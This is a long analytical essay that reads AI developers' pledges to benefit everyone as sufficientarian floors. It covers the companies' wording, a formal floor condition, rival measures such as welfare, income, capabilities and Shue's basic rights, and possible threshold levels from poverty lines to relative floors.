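# "Benefit everyone" as a guaranteed minimum: sufficiency and basic-rights floors in AI developers' pledges

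## What the pledges say and what a floor reading claims

Several companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence have pledged that it will benefit everyone. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each made such a pledge in a charter, a mission statement or a letter from a chief executive. The pledges are short and do not define "benefit". A reader could take them to mean that humanity will be better off in total, that no individual will end up worse off, or that people will share the gains about equally.

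The reading discussed here instead takes the pledge as a floor, meaning a guaranteed level of welfare, security or rights for every person, with no promise about what lies above it. It draws on sufficientarianism, a family of philosophical views on which what matters in distribution is that everyone has enough. "Every person" will mean every person now living. Some of the pledges extend further into the future, but how many people will exist then depends partly on what people do with AI now, which raises separate problems.

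### The wording

The best-known pledge comes from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI gave its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It also committed to using any influence over AGI's deployment "for the benefit of all", and declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", the kind of duty a trustee owes to a beneficiary. *Our structure* still gives this mission, which the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation shares with the company it controls.

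OpenAI also used to say that it wanted AI's benefits to be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reviewed the nine annual forms that OpenAI filed with the US tax authority and found this wording in the forms for 2016 through 2023. The form for 2024, released in November 2025, has only the sentence about all of humanity. Gioino's article is mostly about the word "safely", which OpenAI removed in the same edit, but the removal of "evenly" is more relevant to floors.

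OpenAI's 2026 statements add new sentences to the old one. Altman (2026), writing as chief executive in *Our principles*, said the goal is to put general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible". He envisioned a world where "most people could live more meaningful lives than most are able to today" and, under the heading of universal prosperity, a future "where everyone can have an excellent life". These three phrases, all from one page, differ in what they promise and to whom. In June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that everyone should have "an opportunity for a meaningful share" of the prosperity that AI creates, and listed "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI" among the company's three main goals.

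Google DeepMind describes itself as "working to ensure AI benefits everyone", and on the same page hopes for breakthroughs that could "improve billions of people's lives". The mission line in Google DeepMind's *Finding humour in AI* is to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". This line uses "humanity" instead of "everyone", and humanity as a whole can benefit while some people do not.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, varies its wording the most of the three. It is a public benefit corporation, a company whose legal form includes a public purpose. Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Willison (2026) quotes a 2021 incorporation document that instead gave it as "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". *Claude's Constitution* (Askell,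 Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the mission as ensuring that the world "safely makes the transition through transformative AI", which leaves open who benefits. The only one of these wordings that refers to each person comes from the chief executive, Amodei, who wrote of "a mission to ensure that AI benefits everyone" in a statement on the company's dealings with the US government.

### Three differences that matter

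A promise to benefit everyone is much harder to keep than a promise to benefit as many people as possible. One of the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, guidelines that the Future of Life Institute promotes, is that AI should "benefit and empower as many people as possible". *AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible* (Conn, 2018) collected reactions to this principle. The philosopher Patrick Lin worried that it rests on consequentialism, the view that only results count, and that such reasoning could approve severe harm to a small group for the sake of greater happiness overall. This is a little unfair to the wording, which refers to the number of people who benefit, not to total happiness. But part of his worry still applies, because a rule that maximises the number of beneficiaries will exclude one person whenever that allows it to include two others. Under a promise to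 all, excluding that one person is a failure. With about eight billion people alive, benefiting 99.9 per cent of them would leave out eight million, and "as many people as possible" might still describe the result accurately.

An opportunity also differs from a benefit. A person can have an opportunity for a meaningful share and still end up with none, through illness, bad luck or a poor decision. A floor can consist of opportunities, but then the promise concerns what people are able to get, and somebody has to check that the opportunities are real. OpenAI (2026) explained in its policy agenda that it offers ChatGPT free because everyone should have the "ability to participate" in what AI makes possible. But Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) point out in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that AI needs computing hardware and reliable internet access, so people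 in countries short of both may gain less from it.

A guarantee binds somebody to act when a person falls short, whereas a goal can fail without anybody breaking a promise. OpenAI's mission uses the strong verb "ensure", but Google DeepMind is "working to" ensure, and most of the 2026 sentences depend on "want", "believe", "should" or "our goal". Altman also left room to revise OpenAI's operating principles. He promised to be transparent about when, how and why they change, and acknowledged that the company may have to trade some of users' empowerment for more resilience against AI's risks. OpenAI has already revised its commitments once. In 2018 it promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI before it did, but Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, found no such commitment in the 2026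 text.

### The floor as a formula

Number the people from 1 to n, and write x(i) for the level that person i reaches. The level has to be a level of something, such as income or secured rights, and that something is the currency of the floor. Write t for the threshold, the exact point on the scale at which a person counts as having enough. The floor reading is then one line:

for every person i, x(i) ≥ t.

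The condition holds exactly when the lowest level is at least t. The total, the average and the richest person's level do not affect it. It also differs from a rule to raise the worst-off person as high as possible, because once the lowest level reaches t, the promise is kept and nothing more is required.

This example compares four people's situation today with three ways AI might change it. The threshold is 10, in any units.

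| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Total | Average | Floor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 4 | 8 | 14 | 20 | 46 | 11.5 | not met |
| Outcome A | 6 | 12 | 25 | 57 | 100 | 25 | not met |
| Outcome B | 10 | 12 | 28 | 950 | 1,000 | 250 | met |
| Outcome C | 12 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 52 | 13 | met |

In outcome A, the total more than doubles, three of the four people have enough, and all four are better off than before. A developer could truthfully announce that AI had benefited everyone. On the floor reading, the promise is still broken because Person 1 has 6, which is below the floor. Outcome B satisfies the promise, although Person 4 has 95 times as much as Person 1. Outcome C also satisfies it, although the total is about half of A's and Persons 3 and 4 have less than they do today.

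Outcomes A and C show that the floor reading departs from the ordinary meaning of "benefit". In ordinary English, to benefit somebody is to make them better off than they would otherwise have been, whereas a floor only requires that they reach a certain level. Everyone benefits in A even though the floor is not met, and meeting the floor in C still leaves two people worse off. An interpreter can require both that nobody loses and that everybody reaches t, as in outcome B, but the second condition is the interpreter's addition and does not follow from the word "benefit".

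The formula also describes only an outcome, which can come about by luck. To turn it into a guarantee, someone must promise that it will hold however AI develops, or promise to make up any shortfall.

### What the reading leaves open

Anyone who wants to use the formula has four choices to make, and the pledges settle none of them.

A floor needs a currency, meaning the thing everyone is guaranteed enough of. OpenAI alone has used several: an excellent life, a share in prosperity, and a personal AGI. These are different guarantees, since a person may own a very capable AI system and still be hungry. A floor also needs a level. "Excellent" and "meaningful" sound high, but nobody has attached a number to them. Dennis and colleagues cite a World Bank figure of nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty, so even a floor set at that line would be demanding.

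Who would provide the minimum is also an open question. Altman wrote that governments may need to consider "new economic models" and that no AI lab can ensure a good future alone, which is plausible but leaves it unclear who owes what to whom. Dennis and colleagues distinguish three things a provider could share: the resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and the money that AI earns. Finally, a floor needs a rule for shortfalls, because for some time not everyone may be able to reach the threshold. One candidate is to "maximize the number of people who have enough", the aim in a definition by the economist John Roemer that Alcantud, Mariotti and Veneziani quote. Under this rule, the earlier phrase "as many people as possible" becomes a fallback for when "all" can't be achieved.

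A floor reading rests on two philosophical claims, and the argument fails if they are confused. The positive thesis is that bringing people up to the threshold has special moral importance. In outcome A, giving Person 1 four more units, which would be enough to reach the threshold, would matter more than giving Person 3 four more. The negative thesis is that once everyone has enough, the distribution of the rest does not matter. Someone who holds it sees nothing to correct in outcome B, despite the 950.

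Not every sufficientarian accepts the negative thesis. Timmer (2021) notes that definitions of sufficientarianism combine the positive thesis with either the negative thesis or a "shift thesis", which says that the reasons for caring about distribution change at the threshold but don't disappear. A developer that promised a floor would not need to choose between the negative and shift theses. *Why not More Equality?*, a discussion of the philosopher Liam Shields's version of sufficientarianism, distinguishes being indifferent to inequality above the threshold from being agnostic about it. A developer that promises nothing about that inequality only needs to be agnostic.

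### Does the text support it?

No developer has explicitly adopted the floor reading. None of the mission statements specifies a threshold, the kind of benefit it would measure, or a remedy for a person who falls short.

The floor reading still has some support. "All of humanity" and "everyone" literally refer to each person, and a reading that accepts a high average gives those words no function. Some of OpenAI's newer phrases are close to the language of sufficiency. Altman and Pachocki wrote that AI should be available to everyone "to use as much as they need", and a personal AGI for everyone on Earth fits the formula exactly, with AI systems as the currency and one as the threshold. But the personal AGI is a goal, and a minimum of AI systems does not by itself establish a minimum of welfare. In its tax form for 2024, OpenAI also dropped "evenly" from its mission and wrote "all of humanity"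 where earlier forms had "humanity" or "humanity as a whole". That change would fit a promise of something to everybody with no promise of equality, but it is weak evidence. The sentence about all of humanity had been in the Charter since 2018, alongside the older wording, and in a passage that Gioino quotes, OpenAI explained that its words had changed "to serve the same goal".

The first point against the floor reading is the comparative sense of "benefit". The companies also write often about maximising, which is different from securing a minimum. Anthropic wants decisions that "maximize positive outcomes for humanity in the long run". OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November 2026, states the company's core belief that AI should "maximize human empowerment" and leave people in control. Neither aim has a point at which a person has enough. In a 2026 industrial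 policy paper, quoted at length in Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, OpenAI describes failure as AI controlled by and benefiting "only a few", while most people lack agency and access. A world could avoid that failure and still leave a billion people below any given threshold.

The negative thesis has the least support. OpenAI's Charter opposes uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", and Altman and Pachocki reject a future in which a small number of institutions hold "most of the upside". Askell and colleagues count AI that serves "some narrow class of people" among the biggest risk factors for a global catastrophe. These worries are about the top of the distribution and could arise even if everyone had enough. So the pledges give fair support to the idea that each person must get something, but hardly any to the idea that nothing further matters.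 The floor reading is best taken as a proposal for making the pledges definite enough to check, since it goes beyond what the companies have shown they meant.

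## What the floor is measured in: welfare, income, capabilities or rights

Before anyone can apply the formula for a floor, they have to decide what the floor measures. Basili, Savaglio and Vannucci pose this question in *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* (2026): enough of what? The usual answers are how satisfied people feel, what they earn or consume, what they are able to do, and which rights they hold securely. The choice matters because the same person can be above the floor by one measure and far below it by another.

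### Satisfaction, income and goods

The floor could be a level of felt welfare, such as everyone rating their own life at six out of ten or better. Only the person concerned can observe this directly, so anyone checking the floor has to ask people and believe their answers. This is part of the measure's appeal, because no official decides what a good life contains. But people adjust their hopes to what they can get, forming what philosophers call adaptive preferences. A labourer who has never had enough to eat and never went to school may say that she is content, and a satisfaction floor would count her as having enough. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen made a similar point about very sick people who describe themselves as healthy, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* explains. Such a floor also gives its provider an incentive to lower people's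 expectations, which may cost less than improving their lives.

An income floor correctly places the labourer below the minimum, because a household survey records her low wages whatever she says about her life. Outsiders can check income and goods more easily than the other currencies. Chambers and Ye (2023) base their theory of sufficiency in *Haves and Have-Nots* on consumption because an observer can record how much food or clean water a person has, but not that person's well-being.

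Income is a misleading measure for a disabled person who earns an average wage. She may have to pay for a wheelchair, an adapted home and help with dressing, and even then be unable to reach most of the places her neighbours go. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* uses the term "conversion factors" for the personal, social and environmental conditions that determine what people can do with their means. If her town had step-free buses, for example, she could do more with the same wage. The provider could pay her extra, but to work out how much, it would have to compare what she and others can do with their money, and income would then no longer be the real measure.

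### Capabilities

Sen proposed directly measuring what people can do. A capability is something a person can do or be if they choose, such as being well nourished or getting married. A functioning is a capability the person has realised. Someone who fasts and someone who starves may eat equally little, but only the first has the capability to be well nourished.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum turned this idea into a floor. In ETHOS's *Interview with Martha C Nussbaum* (2007), she described her work as a "minimum threshold conception of justice" covering ten central areas, which range from bodily health to play and control over one's environment. She defined a capability as internal formation combined with external possibility. To be capable of free speech, for example, a person needs both some education and a government that lets them speak. Each capability has its own threshold, and a person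 must reach all ten to reach the floor. Advicenow's *Capabilities as fundamental entitlements*, which summarises one of her essays, notes that citizens may choose in each area whether to use the capability. Someone who could vote but stays at home is therefore not below the floor.

Nussbaum's thresholds also vary from place to place. According to the paper *Nussbaum's political liberalism*, she leaves each nation to set them in line with its history and traditions, and holds that every nation currently falls short. That suits a theory addressed to governments, and Nussbaum (2014) thinks of her list as a constitutional blueprint. Varying thresholds fit less easily with one company's promise to everyone on Earth, which would then mean different things in different countries.

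Checking capabilities is harder than checking income. An inspector can see that a girl is not at school, but to know whether she could go, the inspector would have to know what would happen if she tried. Basili and colleagues assume that all the levels in their model are observable and verifiable. This seems reasonable for literacy or access to a clinic, but much more doubtful for play or for the emotional life that Nussbaum also lists.

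Another objection to Nussbaum's theory, which Stein makes in *Nussbaum: A Utilitarian Critique*, is that it would require spending enormous sums on people who gain very little from attempts to raise them towards a threshold. He adds that she refuses to take a principled position on conflicts between people who are all below it. The first objection assumes that one can compare benefits on a single scale, which Nussbaum denies. But the second doesn't depend on utilitarianism, since anyone with a limited budget has to decide whom to help first.

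### Shue's argument from rights

A floor can also be a set of rights, in which case a person has enough when institutions secure those rights for them. The most influential argument for such a floor comes from the philosopher Henry Shue's *Basic Rights* (1980). Shue held that everyone has a right to physical security and a right to subsistence. Physical security means freedom from murder, torture, rape and assault. His definition of subsistence, quoted in Nickel's *Poverty and Rights* (2005), covers unpolluted air and water, adequate food, clothing and shelter, and minimal preventive health care.

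Tomalty (2020), in *The Link between Subsistence and Human Rights*, sets out the reasoning in steps. With Shue's definition of a right placed first, and security included alongside subsistence, it runs as follows:

1. A right to something gives a person good grounds to demand that society guarantee their actual enjoyment of it against standard threats. These are threats that are common or ordinary, serious, and possible to remedy.
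2. If everyone has a right to y, and nobody can enjoy y without enjoying x, then everyone also has a right to x.
3. Nobody can enjoy any right without enjoying physical security and subsistence.
4. So if people have any rights at all, they have rights to security and subsistence.

The argument is aimed at people who accept a right to free speech or a right against torture but regard food as a matter of charity. If it works, consistency requires them to accept a right to food as well. It has no force against somebody who denies that people have any rights.

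Most of the dispute is about step 3, which Shue defended in two ways. The first is that hunger and illness stop people from using their other rights. A person too sick to leave the house, for example, cannot use freedom of assembly. But as the philosopher Simon Caney replied, some rights, such as equality before the law, do not seem to require any strength. Shue's second and better defence is about coercion. If nothing guarantees a person's food, whoever controls the food can demand that they give up anything else, including things they have a right to. *What Does It Mean To Enjoy Something As a Right?* (Yonehara 2021) gives everyday examples, such as workers who may not criticise the company or form a union because dismissal would mean going hungry, and people who marry unwanted partners in order to survive. Threats of violence can coerce people without physical security in the same way.

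### From "enjoy" to "enjoy securely"

Whether a rights floor has been met depends on what "enjoy" means. Someone who has avoided assault only by luck enjoys freedom from assault in the ordinary sense of the word, but not in Shue's, which requires that institutions give people a reasonable guarantee against standard threats.

Mark Wicclair raised an objection to Shue, which appears in a note to the book. If a society prevented torture effectively but guaranteed nobody food, its hungry members would still seem to enjoy their right not to be tortured. Shue answered that they would be vulnerable to anyone who offered them food in exchange for submitting to a limited amount of non-fatal torture. A critic can respond that the society should ban such bargains too. If it enforces both bans, a malnourished person is secure against torture. Tomalty accepts this reply, and it seems to defeat any claim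 that security from torture without subsistence is inconceivable.

The philosopher Elizabeth Ashford defends a weaker version of this step, which is enough for designing a floor. She drops the claim that other rights are impossible without food and argues instead that nobody can decently secure them without it. A starving person would trade away a right for food only because starving is worse, so just banning the trade leaves that person worse off. Ashford's example is child labour, where a ban can cost a family the income it needs to eat. If enforcing a right should not damage its holder's most fundamental interests, the only acceptable way to end these bargains is to guarantee subsistence.

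Thomas Pogge gives another counterexample. A kidnapper beats and starves a man whose country has always protected its citizens' nationality with strong courts and treaties. The victim has neither security nor subsistence, but he keeps his nationality. Yonehara replies that the victim has his nationality without enjoying it as a right. Where the state does not guarantee security, a kidnapper can confiscate a captive's papers and sell him abroad, and if his government then does nothing, he is stateless in practice. This describes many trafficking victims well, but it is a weaker objection to Pogge's example, in which the country protects nationality unusually carefully. Pogge probably shows that a few rights can survive without Shue's rights to security and subsistence, though most of the rights that people use every day remain exposed to coercion.

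Tomalty rejects a different step in the argument, the move from having a right to having a right to enjoy it securely. My right against assault requires everyone else not to assault me. Protecting me from other people's assaults is a further task, and unless an institution assigns it, no particular person owes it to me. Following Onora O'Neill, Tomalty holds that a right must be claimable, meaning it must be clear against whom the holder has a claim. Unless it is clear who owes the protection, Shue has assumed the guarantee he set out to prove. Tomalty concludes that the argument fails for moral rights that people have simply as human beings, but that it supports a *legal* right to subsistence, since the law can assign the duty to provide it.

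This criticism is less of a problem for a promised floor, because a binding promise to guarantee subsistence establishes who owes it. Tomalty counts contracts among the relationships that can create such rights.

Woodward (2002) argues in *Shue on Basic Rights* that Shue's position leads to a duty to establish a world government, whose coercive power would undermine other rights that Shue's argument supports. Even if no such duty follows, any body strong enough to protect everyone could also threaten them.

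Someone could have both of Shue's rights, security and subsistence, perfectly guaranteed and still clearly not have enough. A man jailed without trial in a humane prison, for example, is entitled to meals, a bed and a doctor, and the guards reliably protect him from violence. Shue could answer that he also considered freedom of movement and political participation as basic rights. Nickel adds basic health care and education, arguing that subsistence covers having a life but neglects being able to lead one. With these additions, the prisoner falls below the rights floor, as he should, but the list of rights moves closer to Nussbaum's list of capabilities.

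### Well fed at someone else's discretion

Two domestic servants eat the same good meals every day. One has a legal claim to public support if she loses her job, while the other has no savings and no such claim, and eats because her employer is kind. Their consumption is identical, and they may be equally satisfied. The second servant can also be well nourished if she chooses, so even a capability measure taken on any given day may show no difference.

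The difference lies in what would happen if the employer's mood changed. A welfare level describes what a person has, whereas security also depends on what the person would still have if something went wrong. One can write this into the formula. Let x(i, s) be the level that person i would have if threat s arose. A secure floor then requires that

for every person i and every standard threat s, x(i, s) ≥ t.

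Only the first servant meets this condition for the threat of dismissal. The word "standard" keeps the demand reasonable, since no institution can protect people against every conceivable disaster.

The second servant's insecurity harms her even if her employer never threatens her, because she has reason to laugh at his jokes, work late and keep quiet about her wages. Yonehara quotes Shue as saying that the fundamental aim of recognising basic rights is to prevent the kind of vulnerability that leaves people at the mercy of others. Pogge (1995) suggests that protecting servants from degrading treatment may require that they can read, know their rights and have enough economic security not to dread losing the job. For Nickel, a "secure" claim is also one that people should not have to earn by good behaviour or by being useful to others.

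An auditor can test for security by looking at what happened to people who lost a job, quarrelled with a patron or fell ill. Laws and assistance programmes are public, so the auditor can examine those too, but an unenforced law gives no protection. By the same test, a person who relies on a free AI system does not have secure access to it if its developer may withdraw it at will.

The table shows the result of applying each currency to the cases so far. "Rights" here means only Shue's rights to security and subsistence, and "depends" means the case as described does not settle the answer.

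| Person | Felt welfare | Income or goods | Capabilities | Rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contented labourer without enough food | enough | not enough | not enough | not enough |
| Disabled person with an average wage | depends | enough | not enough | depends |
| Well-fed prisoner held without trial | depends | enough | not enough | enough |
| Servant fed at her employer's discretion | depends | enough | depends | not enough |

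Capabilities do best on the first three cases. They also handle the servant's case correctly if "able to be well nourished" means able to stay well nourished after being dismissed. A capability floor that includes this security seems the most defensible option, but it is also the hardest to check.

### Whether one part of the floor can replace another

Capabilities, rights and goods all come as lists, so a designer has to decide whether plenty of one item can make up for too little of another. Chambers and Ye distinguish two ways of drawing the line. The more general is a sufficient set, which is any collection of bundles that count as enough. The stricter is a threshold bundle, which sets a minimum amount of every good, and a person has enough only if they reach all the minimums.

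With numbers chosen only for illustration, a threshold bundle of food and clean water might be 2,000 kilocalories and 20 litres a day. A points rule, which is one kind of sufficient set, would instead give one point for every 100 kilocalories and one for every litre, and treat 40 points as enough.

| Person | Food (kcal) | Water (litres) | Points | Points rule | Threshold bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
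| Ana | 2,000 | 20 | 40 | enough | enough |
| Ben | 3,500 | 8 | 43 | enough | not enough |
| Chloe | 1,400 | 60 | 74 | enough | not enough |
| Dev | 2,600 | 25 | 51 | enough | enough |

Under the points rule, all four people have enough, and Chloe has the highest score although she is the hungriest. If Ana's food falls to 1,400 kilocalories, her score drops to 34 points, but six more litres of water bring it back to 40, even though water cannot feed her. Chambers and Ye rule this out with an axiom: if taking some of one good from a person makes society worse off, no amount of another good given to that person can fully repair the loss.

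Chambers and Ye also prove that, given their other conditions, a sufficient set obeys the axiom only if taking the smaller amount of each good from any two sufficient bundles gives another sufficient bundle. The points rule fails this test. Ben's and Chloe's bundles both pass the rule, but the smaller amounts from each, 1,400 kilocalories and 8 litres, score only 22 points, which is too few. A threshold bundle meets the test, because if two bundles each contain at least 2,000 kilocalories and 20 litres, so does the bundle made from their smaller amounts. Apart from technical cases and goods that do not matter for sufficiency, the result leaves only the threshold bundles.

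Whether to adopt the axiom depends on the goods. Chambers and Ye observe that it makes sense for food and clean water but much less for broccoli and cauliflower. A sensible floor would therefore group goods that can replace each other, such as vegetables, into one component and set a separate minimum for each component. Basili and colleagues allow an intermediate approach, with several threshold bundles, any one of which is enough. A floor for keeping warm could accept either a heated home with light clothing or a cooler home with heavy clothing, while still not accepting any amount of clothing as a substitute for a home.

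If the floor is a cash payment, recipients can spend it on anything the market offers. A recipient can spend less on food and buy water if somebody nearby sells it. If nobody does, that person may have the guaranteed income and still go thirsty.

Nussbaum and Shue both take the strict view. Nussbaum argues in *Creating Capabilities* that the central elements of a good life differ in quality as well as quantity, and that putting them all on one numerical scale distorts them. Shue wrote that the enjoyment of basic rights is "an all-or-nothing matter", since each one is necessary for the others. But on the strict view, every component added to the bundle is another way to fall short. A person who far exceeds nine of Nussbaum's thresholds and narrowly misses the tenth is below the floor, and a yes-or-no test doesn't distinguish them from someone who misses all ten.

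## How high the floor could be set and what each level would cost

A floor needs to specify how much people are guaranteed, as well as what is being measured. Possible levels are easiest to compare in money, because researchers have counted how many people live on less than various amounts and estimated the cost of raising them to those amounts. Income is still a flawed measure, so the amounts below only roughly indicate what people can do.

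### From extreme poverty to an excellent life

The lowest level in wide use is the World Bank's extreme poverty line, which rose in June 2025 from $2.15 to $3.00 per person per day. The line is in international dollars, so a person at it can buy each day, in any country, what $3.00 would have bought in the United States in 2021. The World Bank (2026) kept the line at $3.00 in its September update, and its *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) estimates that 811 million people, about one in ten, live below it this year.

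The World Bank sets its poverty lines by taking the median, within each income group, of the lines that countries set for themselves, not by calculating what a person needs (World Bank, 2025). The median is $3.00 for the poorest countries, $4.20 for lower-middle-income countries and $8.30 for upper-middle-income countries. Nearly half of humanity, 3.7 billion people, lives on less than $8.30.

Other researchers define the floor by goods and services instead of money. A decent-living basket lists what a household needs whatever its income, such as enough food, a solid home at a bearable temperature, clean water, a toilet, a refrigerator, health care, schooling and some transport. The number of people who lack part of the basket depends on the list, but *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) states that billions of people cannot meet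 their essential needs. The United Nations Development Programme's multidimensional poverty index gives a narrower count. It covers problems such as hunger, missed schooling and a lack of clean water or electricity, and counts only people who lack at least a third of its weighted items. By this measure, 1.2 billion people are now in acute poverty, 51.5 million more than a year ago, according to *Global poverty index rises for first time since its 2010 creation* (The Straits Times, 2026). Someone who lacks only clean water may therefore be left out of the count, but would still fall below a floor that set a separate minimum for each good.

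A rich country's social minimum is higher still. In 2025, Germany paid a single adult without other means 563 euros a month and covered reasonable rent and heating. Most countries have nothing similar. The United Nations' *No poverty* reports that 3.8 billion people had no social protection in 2023.

Two international standards come closer to this level than the bank's poverty lines. The research blog GlobalDev describes a proposed upper poverty line of $21.50 a day in 2017 prices, ten times the old extreme-poverty line. The economists who proposed it looked for the amount at which people have a high level of material well-being, or at which more money adds little to their lives. They found neither at $6.85, then the bank's highest line. The World Bank's *Poverty* page lists a "prosperity standard" of $28 a day. Our World in Data's *Prosperity gap* (2026) defines the gap as the average factor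 by which incomes would have to grow to reach $28, so progress is reported as a multiple rather than a headcount. For a person on $7 a day, the factor is four.

Altman foresees flourishing "at a level that is currently difficult to imagine", which doesn't put a number on OpenAI's "excellent life". The nearest thing to a figure comes from a thought experiment in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020), which imagines a guaranteed income of $40,000 a year for everyone on Earth, plus futuristic health care and entertainment. That is about $110 a day. The average person consumes $22 a day, according to the World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world*, so the world's current consumption would support only about one person in five at $110, even if everybody else consumed nothing.

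| Level | Per person per day | People below it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme-poverty line | $3.00 | 811 million |
| Lower-middle-income line | $4.20 | between 811 million and 3.7 billion |
| Upper-middle-income line | $8.30 | 3.7 billion |
| Prosperity standard | $28 | more than 3.7 billion |
| $40,000 a year | about $110 | at least four in five people |
| "Excellent life" | no figure | unknown |

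### Methods for fixing the threshold

A critic can call any of these lines arbitrary, since nothing seems to make $3.00 right and $3.10 wrong. A person on $2.99 lives almost the same life as a person on $3.01, yet only the first has a claim to help. The choice of line can also change how many people qualify. When the World Bank changed its line in 2025, and updated its price and survey data at the same time, its count of the extremely poor in 2022 rose from 713 million to 838 million, although the changes had made nobody poorer.

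The objection would be much weaker if something important changed for a person at the threshold. Philosophers have proposed several candidates for such a threshold, although Basili and colleagues find the literature on sufficiency "remarkably elusive" about how to identify the level.

Biological need seems the firmest basis for a floor, because people who eat too little eventually die, but it can justify only a range, perhaps a fairly narrow one for food and water, and not an exact line. Many governments start from biological need when they set a national poverty line, pricing a diet with enough calories and adding an allowance for other essentials. But a builder or a pregnant woman needs more food than an office worker, and the risk of illness falls gradually as a diet improves. The allowance for other essentials depends even more on convention. Biological need also does not support a floor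 as high as an excellent life.

Harry Frankfurt, whose 1987 essay *Equality as a Moral Ideal* started much of the modern debate, argued that a person has enough money when they are content, or could reasonably be content, with having no more than they have. Such a person might still accept a pay rise, but getting more money is not a serious concern for them, and if they are unhappy, money is not the reason. Reaching this point is a real change in a person's life, but it happens at a different level for each person, so the single threshold t becomes a separate t(i) for every individual. The word "reasonably" is meant to handle cases like the contented labourer who never has enough to eat and the millionaire who always wants more. But somebody then has to say how much it is reasonable to be content with, which is close to the question Frankfurt set out to answer.

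Roger Crisp, in a 2003 article, imagined an impartial spectator who enters into everybody's situation and feels compassion for those who are badly off. In his view, people have enough at the point where this compassion stops. His example is a choice between giving fine wine to the rich or to the super-rich of Beverly Hills. The merely rich are worse off, but hardly anyone would feel that compassion requires serving them first. The example makes it plausible that compassion stops somewhere, but it doesn't show where, and two calm, well-informed spectators could disagree. Crisp suggested that eighty years of high-quality life might be enough for anyone. That is far above any poverty line, and "high-quality" still has to be defined. Compassion also seems to fade gradually, so there may be no exact point where it stops.

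David Axelsen and Lasse Nielsen (2015) define having enough as freedom from duress, meaning significant pressure against succeeding in central areas of life. A mother who must accept any job at any wage because the rent is due is under duress, but a lawyer who can't afford a second house is not. This gives a good reason to have a threshold, since people below it have their most important choices forced on them by a lack of means, much as in Shue's cases of coercion. Researchers can also investigate duress, for example by asking whether people could refuse dangerous work or leave a violent partner. But pressure comes in degrees, and no investigation will settle exactly how much is "significant".

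Another response is to use several thresholds. Robert Huseby has defended two, one at basic needs and a higher one at contentment, and the World Bank's three lines are a practical version of the same idea. Each line then matters less, because a person who has just crossed one still has a claim to reach the next. But with hundreds of thresholds, this approach would turn into prioritarianism, the view that helping people matters more the worse off they are, at every level. Prioritarianism has no point at which a person has enough, so it provides no floor to promise.

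None of these methods yields an exact figure, but a promise does not need a uniquely correct one. Nobody can show that people become fit to vote on their eighteenth birthday, yet a voting age of five or forty would clearly be wrong. Similarly, the choice between $3.00 and $3.10 is arbitrary, but the choice between $3.00 and $28 is not, because on all of these accounts except perhaps the biological one, a person at $3.00 is still under heavy pressure in most areas of life. The objection is stronger as a warning about who chooses. A developer free to pick any number in a reasonable range has an incentive to pick the cheapest. To be worth much, its promise would have to state the level, the year of the prices and who may revise it. Leaving the choice to a vote is also possible, but raises other problems.

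### Fixed and moving floors

A floor can be fixed so that it always buys the same goods, or it can rise as the society around it gets richer. The World Bank's poverty line combines the two, keeping the same purchasing power for some years until the bank reviews it against the poverty lines that countries set for themselves. Most of the increase from $2.15 to $3.00 came from changes in these national lines, and the rest came from price changes.

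The difference could become very large if AI makes most people much richer. Something similar has already happened more slowly. By the World Bank's figures, the average person consumed $13 a day in 1990 and the average person in extreme poverty $1.80. In 2026 the averages are $22 and $1.95, so the gap has grown from about $11 to about $20. This comparison is slightly misleading, because hundreds of millions of people left the group by rising above the $3.00 poverty line, and the average for those below it can never exceed $3.00. But the figures do show how far a person who stays near a fixed line can fall behind everyone else.

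The next table compares three kinds of floor in an invented world where the median person has $10 a day and the average is $22. In one future, AI multiplies everybody's income by ten. In the other, only the richest tenth gain, but the average rises by the same amount.

| Floor | Today | Everyone ten times richer | Only the richest tenth gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at $3.00 | $3.00 | $3.00 | $3.00 |
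| Half the median | $5 | $50 | $5 |
| Half the average | $11 | $110 | $110 |

A developer that promised a fixed floor could keep its promise in both futures to a person who has $3.00 while the world average is $220. A floor tied to the median rises only if people in the middle share in the gains, so it stays the same if the profits from AI go to a small group of owners. A floor tied to the average does rise in that case, but the promise is then partly about sharing the gains as well as reaching a minimum.

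Whether a floor should rise as a society gets richer depends on why people need the goods it guarantees. People do not need more calories to stay healthy when their neighbours become rich, but other needs do change. Adam Smith noted in 1776 that a labourer of his day would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt, although the Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen. Today a person without internet access may be unable to apply for a job or see a doctor. Sen concluded that the same capability, such as being able to take part in the life of one's community, can require more goods in a richer society. On this view, the floor should guarantee the same capabilities even as the money needed to secure them rises.

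Axelsen and Nielsen's test gives the same result in areas where people compete. A school certificate that once secured a decent job may no longer do so when most applicants have degrees, or when AI does the work the certificate prepared people for.

Purely relative floors have an opposite fault. If a disaster halves everyone's income, a floor at half the median falls by half as well, and nobody drops below it, although people may be starving. A designer can avoid this by using whichever is higher, a fixed amount a or a share k of the median:

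t = max(a, k × median).

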